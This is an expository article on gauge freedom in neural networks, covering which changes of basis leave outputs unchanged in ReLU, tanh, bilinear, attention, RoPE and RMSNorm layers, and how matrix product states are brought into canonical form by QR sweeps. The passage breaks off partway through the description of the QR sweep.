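# Gauge freedom in neural network hidden layers and canonical forms from tensor networks

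## Hidden layers, changes of basis and tensor networks

Gauge freedom in a neural network is the freedom to change a hidden layer's coordinates and adjust the neighbouring weights so that every input still produces the same output. Tensor networks, which store a very large array of numbers as many small arrays, have the same freedom, and physicists have routine procedures for removing it. These procedures interest interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks compute, because much of what they measure inside a network depends on the choice of coordinates.

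A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, which training adjusts, and most layers then apply a simple nonlinear function to the result. The lists of numbers between input and output are the hidden layers. Write h(x) for the hidden vector that an input x produces, d numbers long, and W for the weight matrix that reads it. The next stage of the network receives

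y = W h(x).

Now take any invertible d by d matrix D. Replace h by Dh, and replace W by WD⁻¹. The next stage receives

(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = W(D⁻¹D)h = Wh,

exactly what it received before. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, states this as a proposition and concludes that a hidden layer has coordinates only up to the action of GL(d), the group of all invertible d by d matrices. The group is large. D has d² entries, so a layer 1,000 numbers wide has a million-parameter family of equivalent descriptions.

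The weights upstream must also absorb the change of basis D. If a linear map A produces the hidden vector, so that h = Ax, then DA replaces A. If a nonlinear function is applied between A and h, most choices of D cannot be moved through it into A, so real architectures allow far fewer changes of basis than GL(d).

### A two-dimensional example

Let the hidden layer have two coordinates and the readout be W = (2, 3). If one input produces the hidden vector (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1), the outputs are 2 and 3.

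Let D have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The hidden vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the readout becomes (2, 1). The outputs are still 2·1 + 1·0 = 2 and 2·1 + 1·1 = 3, but the angle between the two hidden vectors changes from 90 degrees (cosine 0) to 45 degrees (cosine 0.71). The last column below gives the result for a different matrix, with rows (2, 3) and (0, 1).

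| | Original | D with rows (1, 1), (0, 1) | D with rows (2, 3), (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | (2, 3) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| First hidden vector | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Second hidden vector | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Outputs | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Cosine between hidden vectors | 0 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Distance between hidden vectors | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

Ranking the two hidden coordinates by the size of their readout weights puts the second one first in the original description and last in the other two. The cosine also depends on the description. An invertible matrix can send any two independent vectors to any other independent pair, so a suitable D gives these two any cosine strictly between −1 and 1.

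The inner product of Du and Dv is uᵀ(DᵀD)v, so measuring angles after applying D is the same as measuring them in the old coordinates with the matrix G = DᵀD as the metric. In the example, G has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). The off-diagonal 1 is the new inner product of the two hidden vectors, and the diagonal entries are their new squared lengths, which gives the cosine of 1/√(1·2) ≈ 0.71. If D is a rotation or a reflection, G is the identity and no angle changes.

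Cain measured this effect in trained networks. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits, a change of basis with the compensating change in the classifier left every prediction the same but changed the cosine between two hidden vectors by 0.13 on average. About eight of each image's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same. On a small convolutional network for photographs, Cain varied how unevenly D stretches space. When the largest stretch was 20 times the smallest, 37 percent of the images had a new nearest neighbour. Cain applied D directly to the hidden vectors and did not fold it into the earlier weights, so the experiments concern only the layer that reads the representation. They still show that cosine similarity, a standard tool for judging whether a network treats two inputs alike, can change substantially without any change in the network's behaviour.

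### Gauge, in physics and here

The word "gauge" comes from a failed theory that the mathematician Hermann Weyl proposed in 1918 to unite gravity and electromagnetism. In its geometry, one may choose the standard of length separately at every point of spacetime. Weyl used the German stem *Eich-*, from *eichen*, to calibrate. O'Raifeartaigh and Straumann write in *Early History of Gauge Theories and Kaluza-Klein Theories* that the stem probably comes from the Latin *aequare*, to make equal. Einstein immediately saw that the theory would make the rate of an atomic clock depend on the route it had travelled, which the stable spectra of atoms rule out.

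In 1926 Vladimir Fock found that the quantum equation for a charged particle keeps its form if one changes the electromagnetic potentials and multiplies the particle's wave function by a matching phase. Weyl made this a general principle, and the gauge idea now applied to phase instead of length. One of his 1929 papers contains the first use of "gauge invariance" in English, according to *Historical roots of gauge invariance* (Jackson and Okun, 2001).

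Classical electromagnetism has the same structure in a simpler form. Physicists can measure the electric and magnetic fields, but not the local values of the scalar and vector potentials from which they derive those fields. Many different potentials yield the same fields. For calculations, physicists choose among them by imposing an extra condition, such as requiring the vector potential to have zero divergence (the Coulomb gauge). Jackson and Okun list seven such conditions, and physicists use whichever is most convenient.

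In *Unification of Symmetries Inside Neural Networks*, Hashimoto, Hirono and Sannai (2024) apply this scheme to neural networks. They treat the function a network computes as the observable and the network's redundant parameters as the gauge freedom. The terms correspond as follows.

A *gauge transformation* changes a model's internal coordinates and compensates elsewhere in the model, so that the input-output function stays the same. The *orbit* of a description is the set of all descriptions that gauge transformations can reach from it. In the two-dimensional example, the orbit contains every readout except (0, 0), each with its own pair of hidden vectors, so we can infer almost nothing from the readout weights alone.

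*Gauge fixing* means adopting a rule that selects one representative from the orbit. One possible rule for the example is that the readout must be (1, 0), as it is in the last column of the table. The first hidden coordinate is then the output. This rule still leaves some freedom, called the *residual gauge*. Applying any further matrix with first row (1, 0) and second row (a, b), where b is not zero, keeps the readout at (1, 0) but rescales the second coordinate and adds a multiple of the first to it.

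A *gauge-invariant quantity* has the same value everywhere on the orbit. The outputs 2 and 3 are gauge-invariant, and so is the linear independence of the two hidden vectors, but the vectors' lengths and the cosine and distance between them are not.

One rule people use in practice is whitening, which picks coordinates in which the hidden vectors have identity covariance over a dataset. Cain proposes it as a canonical gauge. Whitening fixes the metric, and hence the angles, but it doesn't fix the directions of the axes, because whitened data stays white when rotated.

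The analogy with physics is weak in one respect. Physical gauge symmetry is usually local in spacetime, so the phase of the wave function can shift by a different amount at every place and moment. Marateck explains in *The Differential Geometry and Physical Basis for the Applications of Feynman Diagrams* that this local freedom requires a compensating field, and so determines how charged matter interacts with electromagnetism. In a neural network, the freedom is local to a layer or a connection. The same matrix D applies to every input, and an ordinary adjacent weight matrix compensates for it.

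Hashimoto and colleagues think the resemblance is closer than that, because they see a rescaling of only the weights attached to one unit as local in much the same sense. They also show that if depth is treated as a continuous time, the weights of a linear network transform by the same formula as gauge fields in theories with non-commuting transformations. Ordinary architectures limit this layer-by-layer freedom, though. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) finds that in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, one can choose a basis separately inside each attention head, but the connections that carry each layer's input past it force the rest of the network to share a single rotation. The dispute matters little for describing hidden layers, since the definitions above need only a group of transformations and a function that they leave unchanged.

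### Tensors, bonds and isometries

A tensor, for present purposes, is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A vector has one index and a matrix has two. A colour image has three: row, column and colour channel. To *contract* two tensors is to match them on a shared index, multiply the matching entries and sum over that index. Matrix multiplication is the familiar case,

Mᵢₖ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ Aⱼₖ,

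where the sum runs over j and the indices i and k stay free.

A *tensor network* is a large tensor written as several smaller ones with contractions between them. Each summed index is a *bond*, and the number of values it takes is the bond dimension. An array with 30 two-valued indices has about a billion entries, while a chain of 30 small tensors, one for each index, with bonds of dimension 10 between neighbours, has fewer than 6,000. Such a chain is called a *matrix product state*. Not every large array can be written this compactly, but many quantum states of interest to physicists can, at least approximately.

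What follows relies mainly on three pieces of matrix algebra. An *isometry* is an m by n matrix Q, with m at least n, whose columns are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and any two are at right angles. This is equivalent to QᵀQ being the n by n identity. An isometry therefore preserves lengths and angles, even when it maps vectors into a larger space. If m equals n, it is a rotation or a reflection. If m is larger than n, QQᵀ is a projection onto the n-dimensional subspace spanned by Q's columns, rather than the identity.

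The *QR decomposition* splits an m by n matrix, again with m at least n, into an m by n isometry Q and an n by n upper triangular matrix R. For example, the matrix with rows (3, −1) and (4, 7) has first column (3, 4), which has length 5, so the first column of Q is (0.6, 0.8). The second column, (−1, 7), has overlap 5 with this direction. Subtracting the part along it leaves (−4, 3), which also has length 5, so the second column of Q is (−0.8, 0.6). R has the two lengths on its diagonal and the overlap above the diagonal, so its rows are (5, 5) and (0, 5).

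The *singular value decomposition*, or SVD, writes an m by n matrix as USVᵀ. With k the smaller of m and n, U is an m by k isometry, V is an n by k isometry, and S is a k by k diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers, the singular values, in descending order. The SVD splits the matrix into independent channels, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction and scales it by a singular value. Dropping the channels with the smallest singular values gives the best approximation of lower rank. The singular values are unique, but the directions need not be. Flipping the sign of a column of U and of the matching column of V leaves the matrix unchanged, and *Density-matrix renormalization group* (2023) notes that when several singular values are equal, the corresponding directions can be rotated among themselves. QR does not give the singular values, but *Open source Matrix Product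 States* (2017) estimates that it is roughly twice as fast.

All three extend to tensors with more than two indices. One splits the indices into two groups and uses the first group to index the rows of a matrix and the second to index its columns.

### The smallest tensor network

Two consecutive linear layers with no activation function between them compute WAx. The product M = WA is a tensor network with two tensors and one bond, which is the hidden layer. Replacing W with WD⁻¹ and A with DA, for any invertible matrix D, leaves M unchanged. If the width of the bond equals the rank of M, these transformations produce every factorization of M with that width.

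The same step works with any number of tensors. *Bounding Classical and Quantum Correlations in Bayesian Networks with Quasiprobabilities* (2026) defines it for any bond of any tensor network as applying an invertible matrix X to the tensor at one end and (Xᵀ)⁻¹ to the tensor at the other. The sum over the bond consists of inner products uᵀw, and (Xu)ᵀ(Xᵀ)⁻¹w = uᵀXᵀ(Xᵀ)⁻¹w = uᵀw, so the tensor that the whole network represents is unchanged. *The density-matrix renormalization group in the age of matrix product states* (2010), a standard review, states the version for chains and adds that a good choice of X can simplify calculations drastically.

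The decompositions supply such choices. Let the second layer W be the matrix with rows (3, −1) and (4, 7), and let the first layer A be the identity. Factor W into QR, keep Q as the new second layer and replace A with RA. This is a gauge transformation with D = R (five times the D of the earlier example), and it makes the second layer an isometry. Before the transformation, W has singular values of about 8.09 and 3.09, and A has 1 and 1. Afterwards, the second layer has 1 and 1, and the first has 8.09 and 3.09. The product has singular values of about 8.09 and 3.09 in both cases, so an analyst who reported that the original second layer strongly amplifies one hidden direction would be describing a choice of coordinates.

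Physicists repeat this QR step from tensor to tensor along a chain to reach a canonical form. For two layers, the SVD of the product goes further and gives hidden axes ordered by their effect on the output, which are unique up to sign when the singular values differ. Although this distinguishes the axes mathematically, it doesn't make them meaningful. An axis with a large effect on the output may still correspond to nothing a person would recognise, and the coordinates that training produced may be easier to interpret. This leaves open which coordinates, if any, a person should use to understand the network.

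## Which changes of basis leave a network's output unchanged

The weights that read a hidden layer can absorb any invertible matrix, but a nonlinear function usually keeps the weights upstream from doing the same. Suppose h = σ(Ax), where σ is an *activation function*, a nonlinear function that the layer applies to each coordinate separately. Upstream of h, only A can change. Replacing it with CA amounts to a change of basis of h only if C has the same effect before the nonlinearity as some invertible matrix D has after it:

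σ(Cz) = Dσ(z) for every vector z.

An invertible change of basis C before the activation function σ leaves the network's output unchanged if some invertible matrix D satisfies σ(Cx) = Dσ(x) for all x, and the next weight matrix W is replaced by WD⁻¹. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) calls the set of such matrices C the *intertwiner group* of the activation function. Without an activation function, every invertible C qualifies with D = C, so the group is the full GL(d) of a linear connection.

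### ReLU, tanh and other activation functions

The activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the network's output. This doesn't work for negative factors, because ReLU(−z) is not a fixed multiple of ReLU(z). At z = −1, for example, ReLU(−z) is 1 but ReLU(z) is 0.

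Mixing two units also fails to preserve the network's output. If a new unit receives z₁ + z₂, its output ReLU(z₁ + z₂) would have to equal p·ReLU(z₁) + q·ReLU(z₂) for some constants p and q. Setting (z₁, z₂) to (1, 0) gives p = 1, and setting it to (0, 1) gives q = 1. But at (1, −1) the new unit outputs 0, while the combination equals 1. C can therefore only reorder units and rescale them by positive factors, so it must be a permutation matrix times a diagonal matrix with positive entries.

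For tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, the identity tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) allows sign flips. Rescaling isn't allowed. If tanh(cz) were a multiple of tanh(z) for some positive c, the two would have to be equal, because both approach 1 for large z. But their slopes at zero are c and 1, so c must be 1. The allowed matrices are therefore reorderings combined with sign flips, which form a finite set. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, allows only reorderings.

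*Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) restates a theorem by Godfrey and colleagues that covers nearly every activation function in use. If the function is neither constant nor linear and is differentiable except at finitely many points, then under a mild extra condition every allowed change-of-basis matrix is a permutation times a diagonal matrix, which rules out rotations that mix units. The activation function determines only which diagonal entries are possible.

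Godfrey and colleagues checked this on a small convolutional network that classifies photographs with about 87 percent accuracy. They multiplied one layer's weights by either a random matrix from the ReLU group or a random orthogonal matrix, froze the network up to that layer, and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy with matrices from the ReLU group than with orthogonal ones. For a random orthogonal matrix, almost surely no matrix absorbed into the next layer can undo the change on every input, so retraining could only repair the network approximately.

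### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer has no separate activation function. Hidden unit i computes the product hᵢ = (uᵢ·x)(vᵢ·x) from two weight vectors, and an output matrix P combines the units into the layer's output y = Ph. When a second bilinear layer takes y directly as its input, with no skip connection or normalisation, it multiplies Uy and Vy entry by entry, where U and V are its two input projections. For any invertible matrix D, replacing P with DP, U with UD⁻¹ and V with VD⁻¹ leaves these products unchanged. The connection between the layers therefore has the full gauge freedom GL(d), where d is the dimension of y, even though the network is nonlinear.

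The units inside a bilinear layer have much less freedom. One can multiply uᵢ by a and vᵢ by b, for any nonzero a and b, and divide the ith column of P by ab. One can also reorder the units, or swap uᵢ and vᵢ within a unit, since the order of multiplication doesn't matter. To mix two units, a single new unit would have to compute

(u₁·x)(v₁·x) + (u₂·x)(v₂·x)

as one product of two linear functions. The symmetric matrix that represents such a product has rank at most 2. If the four weight vectors are linearly independent, the sum has rank 4, so no single unit can compute it. Godfrey and colleagues' result for polynomial activations agrees: a layer that raises each coordinate to a fixed power (of at least 2) allows only reorderings and nonzero rescalings. Squaring is the bilinear case with uᵢ = vᵢ.

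This leaves open whether an entirely different set of units could add up to the same layer. That depends on when a decomposition of a third-order tensor is unique.

### Attention heads

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. A layer has several attention *heads* that work in parallel. From the vector xₘ at position m, a head computes a query W_Q xₘ, a key W_K xₘ and a value W_V xₘ, all usually of much lower dimension than xₘ. The score between positions m and n is the inner product of the query at m and the key at n, up to a constant factor. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head averages the values with these weights, and a matrix W_O maps the average back to the dimension of xₘ.

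The score is

(W_Q xₘ)ᵀ(W_K xₙ) = xₘᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xₙ,

so the query and key matrices matter only through the product W_QᵀW_K. For any invertible Λ, replace W_Q with ΛW_Q and W_K with (Λᵀ)⁻¹W_K. The new product is W_QᵀΛᵀ(Λᵀ)⁻¹W_K, which equals the old one. The softmax places no restriction on Λ because the scores are the same before it acts.

The value and output matrices have a separate freedom. If aₘₙ are the attention weights, the head's output at position m is W_O Σₙ aₘₙ W_V xₙ. Replacing W_V with NW_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹, for any invertible N, leaves this output unchanged, because the attention weights are plain numbers, so N moves out of the sum and cancels against N⁻¹. Each head therefore has one invertible matrix of freedom for its queries and keys and another for its values and outputs. The layer adds up its heads' outputs, so reordering the heads also leaves the layer's output unchanged.

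*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo and colleagues, 2025) proves that attention has no other symmetries when the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V have the highest rank that the head width allows and W_QᵀW_K differs between heads. Randomly initialised weights almost always meet both conditions. The proof first shows that if several heads have distinct products W_QᵀW_K and their outputs sum to zero on every input of every length, then W_O W_V is zero for each head. Two attention modules that compute the same function must therefore contain the same heads in some order, with the same two products in each. The proof then uses the fact about two linear layers, that two factorizations of a matrix through a bond as wide as its rank differ only by an invertible matrix on the bond.

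### Wang and Wang's characterisation

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, obtain the same group for standard multi-head attention and describe it in the language of gauge theory. For h heads with query-key width dₖ and value width dᵥ, it is

(GL(dₖ)ʰ × GL(dᵥ)ʰ) ⋊ Sₕ,

where Sₕ is the group of permutations of the heads. The symbol ⋊ indicates that permuting the heads also permutes the matrices attached to them. The result holds for generic parameters, meaning that the projection matrices have full column rank and the heads satisfy a condition that Wang and Wang call attention controllability.

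Their proof has three main parts. First, they determine all infinitesimal changes to the weights that preserve the function, and find only those that the known matrices generate. This rules out any other continuous family of symmetries, but not isolated symmetries that no continuous path reaches. Next, they prove that two equivalent settings of the weights produce the same attention weights, up to a reordering of heads. Finally, they show that the query-key and value-output transformations factor independently, so no symmetry links the two.

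They also tested pretrained GPT-2 models with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations from the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, which confirms the algebra in real models. Transformations outside the group produced large errors. This is weaker evidence, because each failure rules out only the transformation tested, so the claim that the group is complete rests on the proof.

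The number of redundant dimensions is easy to work out. A model with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and heads of width 64 has

12 × 12 × (64² + 64²) = 1,179,648

of them. Wang and Wang report over 1.1 million for a model with 110 million parameters, so about one parameter in a hundred is redundant in this sense.

### Rotary positions and shared keys

Many newer language models have less freedom in their queries and keys because they use *rotary position embeddings* (RoPE). RoPE divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score between positions m and n then depends on

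W_Qᵀ R(τ) W_K, with τ = n − m,

where R(τ) rotates each plane by τ times its own rate. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, derive what is left of the symmetry. Suppose Λ multiplies W_Q and Λ′ multiplies W_K. Preserving every score requires ΛᵀR(τ)Λ′ = R(τ) for all τ. At τ = 0 there is no rotation, so Λ′ must be (Λᵀ)⁻¹, as before. Substituting this back shows that Λ′ must commute with every R(τ).

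If the planes rotate at different rates, a matrix that commutes with all the rotations can't mix them. Within each plane, such a matrix can only rotate and rescale, which is the same as multiplying by a nonzero complex number. Each plane therefore contributes two free numbers, and a head has dₖ/2 planes, so the query-key freedom falls from dₖ² dimensions to dₖ, or from 4,096 to 64 in a head of width 64. The value-output freedom is unchanged because RoPE is not applied to the values. With RoPE, the 12-layer model would have 12 × 12 × (64 + 64²) = 599,040 redundant dimensions, about half as many as before.

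Wang and Wang give the same reduced group. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that this group is complete under conditions like those for ordinary attention. They also show that the older sinusoidal method of marking positions, which adds a fixed vector to each token, leaves the attention group unchanged because it only shifts the input and puts nothing between W_Q and W_K.

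The scale factors that remain free under RoPE are independent across planes, so two equivalent models can have different cosines between the same pair of keys. Yao and colleagues point out that the transformation relating these models does not change the vectors that enter and leave the attention layer. Whether an angle is arbitrary can therefore depend on where in the network it is measured.

Many models also let several query heads share one set of keys and values, a design called *grouped-query attention*. Because the query heads in a group share one key matrix, they must all undergo the same change of basis. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts one free number per head dimension per group when a model combines this design with RoPE. A layer with 32 query heads of width 128 in 8 groups therefore has 8 × 128 = 1,024 free numbers for its queries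 and keys. With separate keys for each head and no RoPE, the same layer would have 32 × 128² = 524,288.

### The residual stream

The *residual stream* is the running vector in a transformer to which every attention and MLP layer adds its output. An MLP layer is a pair of weight matrices with an activation function between them. Because the outputs are added, all layers must share one basis. If a change of basis D turns the stream x into Dx, a layer that added F must now add DF for the sum to be in a single basis. A change of basis at one depth must therefore be applied at every other depth.

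Each layer normalises the stream before reading it, which prevents D from being an arbitrary invertible matrix. Recent open models usually use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so n(x) = √d·x/|x|. After this division, a later matrix cannot generally undo D. For example, suppose D doubles the first coordinate in two dimensions. Then D(1, 0) = (2, 0) normalises to the same vector as (1, 0), and D leaves (0, 1) unchanged. A later matrix that compensates for D would have to leave both axes unchanged, so it would have to be the identity. But the identity fails for (1, 1), because D sends it to (2, 1), which normalises to about (1.26, 0.63) instead of (1, 1).

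If n(Dx) = Bn(x) for every x, then Dx and Bx always point in the same direction, so B must be a multiple of D. D must then stretch every vector by the same factor. An orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation or reflection) does this because |Qx| = |x|, so n(Qx) = Qn(x). Multiplying the whole stream by a positive number also leaves the network's output unchanged. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced this normalization, shows that rescaling the input doesn't change the normalized output, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

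In *SliceGPT*, a method for compressing language models, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) apply the orthogonal change of basis throughout a transformer. They apply Q to the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and to every matrix that writes to the stream. They apply Qᵀ to the input side of every matrix that reads from the stream, including the final one, which produces the predictions. Each normalised vector is then rotated, but the next matrix undoes the rotation, so the layer computes the same result as before. In a stream 768 numbers wide, the choice of Q adds 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 redundant dimensions to those inside the heads.

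#### Gains

Real RMSNorm layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned *gain*, and a rotation doesn't commute with unequal gains. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains are kept as separate parameters, the only orthogonal changes of basis that preserve the output are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates, unless two coordinates have equal gains in every normalisation layer. In five public models, Sweeney found many coordinates with equal gains within a single layer, but no pair with equal gains in every layer.

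If we fold the gains into the next weight matrix and set them all to 1, any orthogonal change of basis again leaves the output unchanged. The network keeps the same architecture, with different parameter values. However, individual coordinates lose their identity, which matters to anyone who has published a list of important coordinates or wants to transfer such a list between models.

Sweeney also measured how exactly the smaller groups preserve a network's output. Random permitted relabellings of seven models changed their raw output scores by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which does not use RMSNorm, changed the scores by 105.8.

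#### LayerNorm

GPT-2 and other older transformers use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries before rescaling it. Subtracting the mean is multiplication by M = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where 1 is the vector of all ones, and it removes the vector's component along 1. A rotation that moves the all-ones direction changes which component LayerNorm removes, so LayerNorm does not commute with arbitrary rotations (*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, 2026).

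The restriction disappears if one subtracts the mean before writing to the stream. Every LayerNorm that reads the stream discards the mean, so removing it earlier doesn't change the output. Ashkboos and colleagues do this by multiplying the embedding matrix and each layer's output matrix by M, and *GLF-Q* (2026) gives the same procedure for vision transformers. Centring is linear, so if the stream has mean zero and each layer adds a vector with mean zero, the sum has mean zero too. LayerNorm's own subtraction then does nothing, and RMSNorm can replace LayerNorm. Once the gains and offsets have moved into the next weights, a change of basis by any orthogonal matrix leaves the output unchanged. Multiplying by M removes one direction that the network never used, so M is not invertible and this first step is not itself a change of basis.

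| Location | Allowed changes | Free dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear connection of width d, including one between bilinear layers | Any invertible matrix | d² |
| d ReLU units | Reordering, positive rescaling | d |
| d tanh units | Reordering, sign flips | 0 |
| d GELU units | Reordering | 0 |
| d units inside a bilinear layer | Reordering, nonzero rescaling, swapping the two inputs | 2d |
| Queries and keys of one head of width k | Any invertible matrix | k² |
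| The same with RoPE | Rotating and rescaling each plane | k |
| Values and outputs of one head of width k | Any invertible matrix | k² |
| Residual stream of width d with RMSNorm, gains folded in | One orthogonal matrix for all layers, one overall scale | d(d − 1)/2 + 1 |

Wang and Wang write the group of a complete model as a product of separate groups, one for each layer. A rotation that all layers share does not fit into such a product, so it is safer to read their theorem as a complete account of attention than of the whole transformer. Tran and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they know of no work that characterises every symmetry across the layers of a deep model. The table therefore lists only known symmetries, and a deep network may have others.

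### Parameter symmetries and changes of description

A *parameter symmetry* replaces one setting of the weights with another setting of the same architecture that computes the same function. Every entry in the table is a parameter symmetry. A *change of description* is less restrictive because the network still computes h, while an analyst records Dh and applies WD⁻¹ to it. This works for any invertible D and any hidden layer, however the network produced h.

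A ReLU layer's outputs are never negative. Rotating the hidden vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees clockwise gives about (0.71, −0.71), which no ReLU layer can output. The rotated vectors are still a valid record of what the layer computed, but no network of the same architecture has them as its activations. A network that did would need the rotation D as an extra layer.

Rotations that the weights cannot fully absorb add computation when the network runs. *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates a language model's internal vectors so that rounding them to fewer bits causes less error. The weights can absorb its rotation between an attention head's values and output matrix, but cannot fully absorb the one it applies after the nonlinearity of an MLP layer. SliceGPT also adds computation, because it uses a different rotation for each transformer block and so needs an additional matrix on every skip connection.

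Cain's proposition that hidden layers have coordinates only up to GL(d) is correct about the layer that reads them, because (WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh for any invertible matrix D. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the ReLU group consists of exactly those matrices that map the set of positive coordinate axes to itself, so the nonlinearity distinguishes these axes from all others. Cain's proposition therefore does not imply that training could equally well have produced any other basis, or that the individual units of a ReLU layer are an arbitrary choice of axes. However, the next layer reads linear combinations of units, so the information it uses may lie along directions that match no single unit, and an analyst may have good reason to describe the layer in those directions.

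A parameter symmetry changes the weights without changing the function the network computes, so a measurement that changes under the symmetry can't be a property of that function. Yao and colleagues therefore require a claim about the model to hold under every transformation that the architecture allows at that point in the network, though an analyst may choose to require more.

Training returns one particular set of weights, so the angles between the trained network's keys are facts about that network, even if other weights would produce the same output. These facts depend on both the weights and the training process that produced them. To claim anything more general, a researcher has to show that the angles recur across random seeds and training runs.

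### Networks with redundant units

All these results set aside special parameter values at which the network has more equivalent settings than usual. Farrugia-Roberts, in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023), works them out completely for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. With one input, such a network computes

f(x) = d + Σᵢ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ).

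Hector Sussmann proved in 1992 that if no smaller network of this type computes the same function, then reordering units and flipping their signs gives all the equivalent parameter settings. A network with h hidden units has 2ʰ·h! such settings, which are isolated points in parameter space.

A unit is redundant in one of four cases: its outgoing weight a is zero, its incoming weight b is zero, its b and c are the same as another unit's, or its b and c are the negatives of another unit's. Each case creates a continuous family of parameter settings that give the same output. If a = 0, the values of b and c have no effect. If b = 0, the unit outputs a constant, so changing the output bias d can offset any change in a or c. If two units have the same b and c, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.

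Farrugia-Roberts proves that if a network has even one redundant unit, paths made of straight segments connect all of its equivalent weight settings. One can first set all three of the redundant unit's weights to zero, then use it as temporary storage by gradually copying another unit's incoming weights into it, transferring the outgoing weight, and clearing the original. Enough of these moves can swap any two units or flip a sign without ever changing the function. Farrugia-Roberts also proves that at most seven segments are needed when half of the units would be enough to compute the function.

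Such parameters have measure zero, so a random choice of weights would never hit them. Trained weights aren't random, though, and Farrugia-Roberts argues that training may favour networks that could be smaller. A nearly redundant network also has transformations that almost preserve its output.

Other architectures have similar special cases. If two attention heads have the same product W_QᵀW_K, they attend to the same positions, and only the sum of their products W_O W_V affects the output. If a row of W_Q is zero, the matching row of W_K can take any value. If one unit in a bilinear layer computes x₁², another computes x₂², and both have the same output weights, they affect the output only through x₁² + x₂². Rotating the two axes doesn't change this sum, so these units can be rotated into each other, although bilinear units in general cannot mix.

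## Canonical forms and QR sweeps in matrix product states

The bonds of a matrix product state have no activation function or normalisation, so each has the full gauge freedom of a linear connection. Physicists remove most of this freedom with a sweep of matrix factorizations along the chain, because a poor choice of gauge can make an important hidden direction look negligible. In one description of a 2 by 2 array, for example, a direction that looks negligible accounts for half of the array's squared norm.

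### The chain and its gauge freedom

Take an array ψ with L indices, each of which has n possible values. In quantum physics, ψ might describe a row of L particles with n levels each. The entry ψ(i₁, …, i_L) is then the amplitude of one joint configuration, and its square, divided by the sum of all the squares, is the probability of that configuration. (Amplitudes are complex in general. The formulas here use real numbers, and for complex ones a conjugate transpose replaces each transpose.)

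A matrix product state writes every entry as a product of matrices:

ψ(i₁, i₂, …, i_L) = T₁(i₁) T₂(i₂) ⋯ T_L(i_L).

Site k of the chain holds n matrices, T_k(1) to T_k(n), and the value of the index i_k selects one of them. The matrices at the first site are single rows and those at the last site are single columns, so the product of the selected matrices is a number. The n matrices at an interior site form a tensor with three indices: the open index i_k and one bond on each side. Each bond has dimension χ.

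Any array can be written in this form if the bond dimension is large enough. *Matrix Product State Representations*, by Perez-Garcia, Verstraete and colleagues, gives n^⌊L/2⌋ as a sufficient bond dimension for L indices that take n values each. For 30 two-valued indices that is 32,768, which is too large to save any storage over the full array.

A gauge transformation on the bond between T_k and T_{k+1} inserts an invertible matrix X and its inverse, so T_k(i) becomes T_k(i)X for every i and T_{k+1}(j) becomes X⁻¹T_{k+1}(j) for every j. Perez-Garcia and colleagues also prove that an open chain has no other freedom. Matrices inserted on the bonds take any description of ψ to the same canonical form, although these matrices may be rectangular if the description has wider bonds than necessary.

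Let M be the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), viewed as a two-index array ψ(i, j). Its squared norm is 9 + 16 + 25 = 50. A two-site chain for M is any factorization of it, for example M = AB, where A has rows (3, 0) and (4, 0.5), and B is diagonal with entries 1 and 10. The rows of A are the matrices of the first site, and the columns of B are those of the second. This factorization comes from the trivial one, M times the identity, by inserting XX⁻¹ on the bond, where X = diag(1, 0.1).

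The second column of A is (0, 0.5), which accounts for 1 percent of A's squared norm, but B multiplies that column by 10. Someone who looked only at A might drop the column to reduce the bond dimension to 1. The chain would then give the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), which loses 25 of the original 50 units of squared norm.

Gauge freedom also makes chains hard to compare. *Tensor Networks* (2012) notes that two descriptions of the same state can look very different, and fixes the gauge by putting every chain into a canonical form.

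### The QR sweep

The sweep starts at the left end of the chain. At site k, with left bond dimension χ and right bond dimension χ′, it takes four steps.

1. *Reshape.* Stack the matrices T_k(1), …, T_k(n) on top of one another, which gives a single matrix with nχ rows and χ′ columns.
2. *Factor.* Compute the QR decomposition of this matrix.
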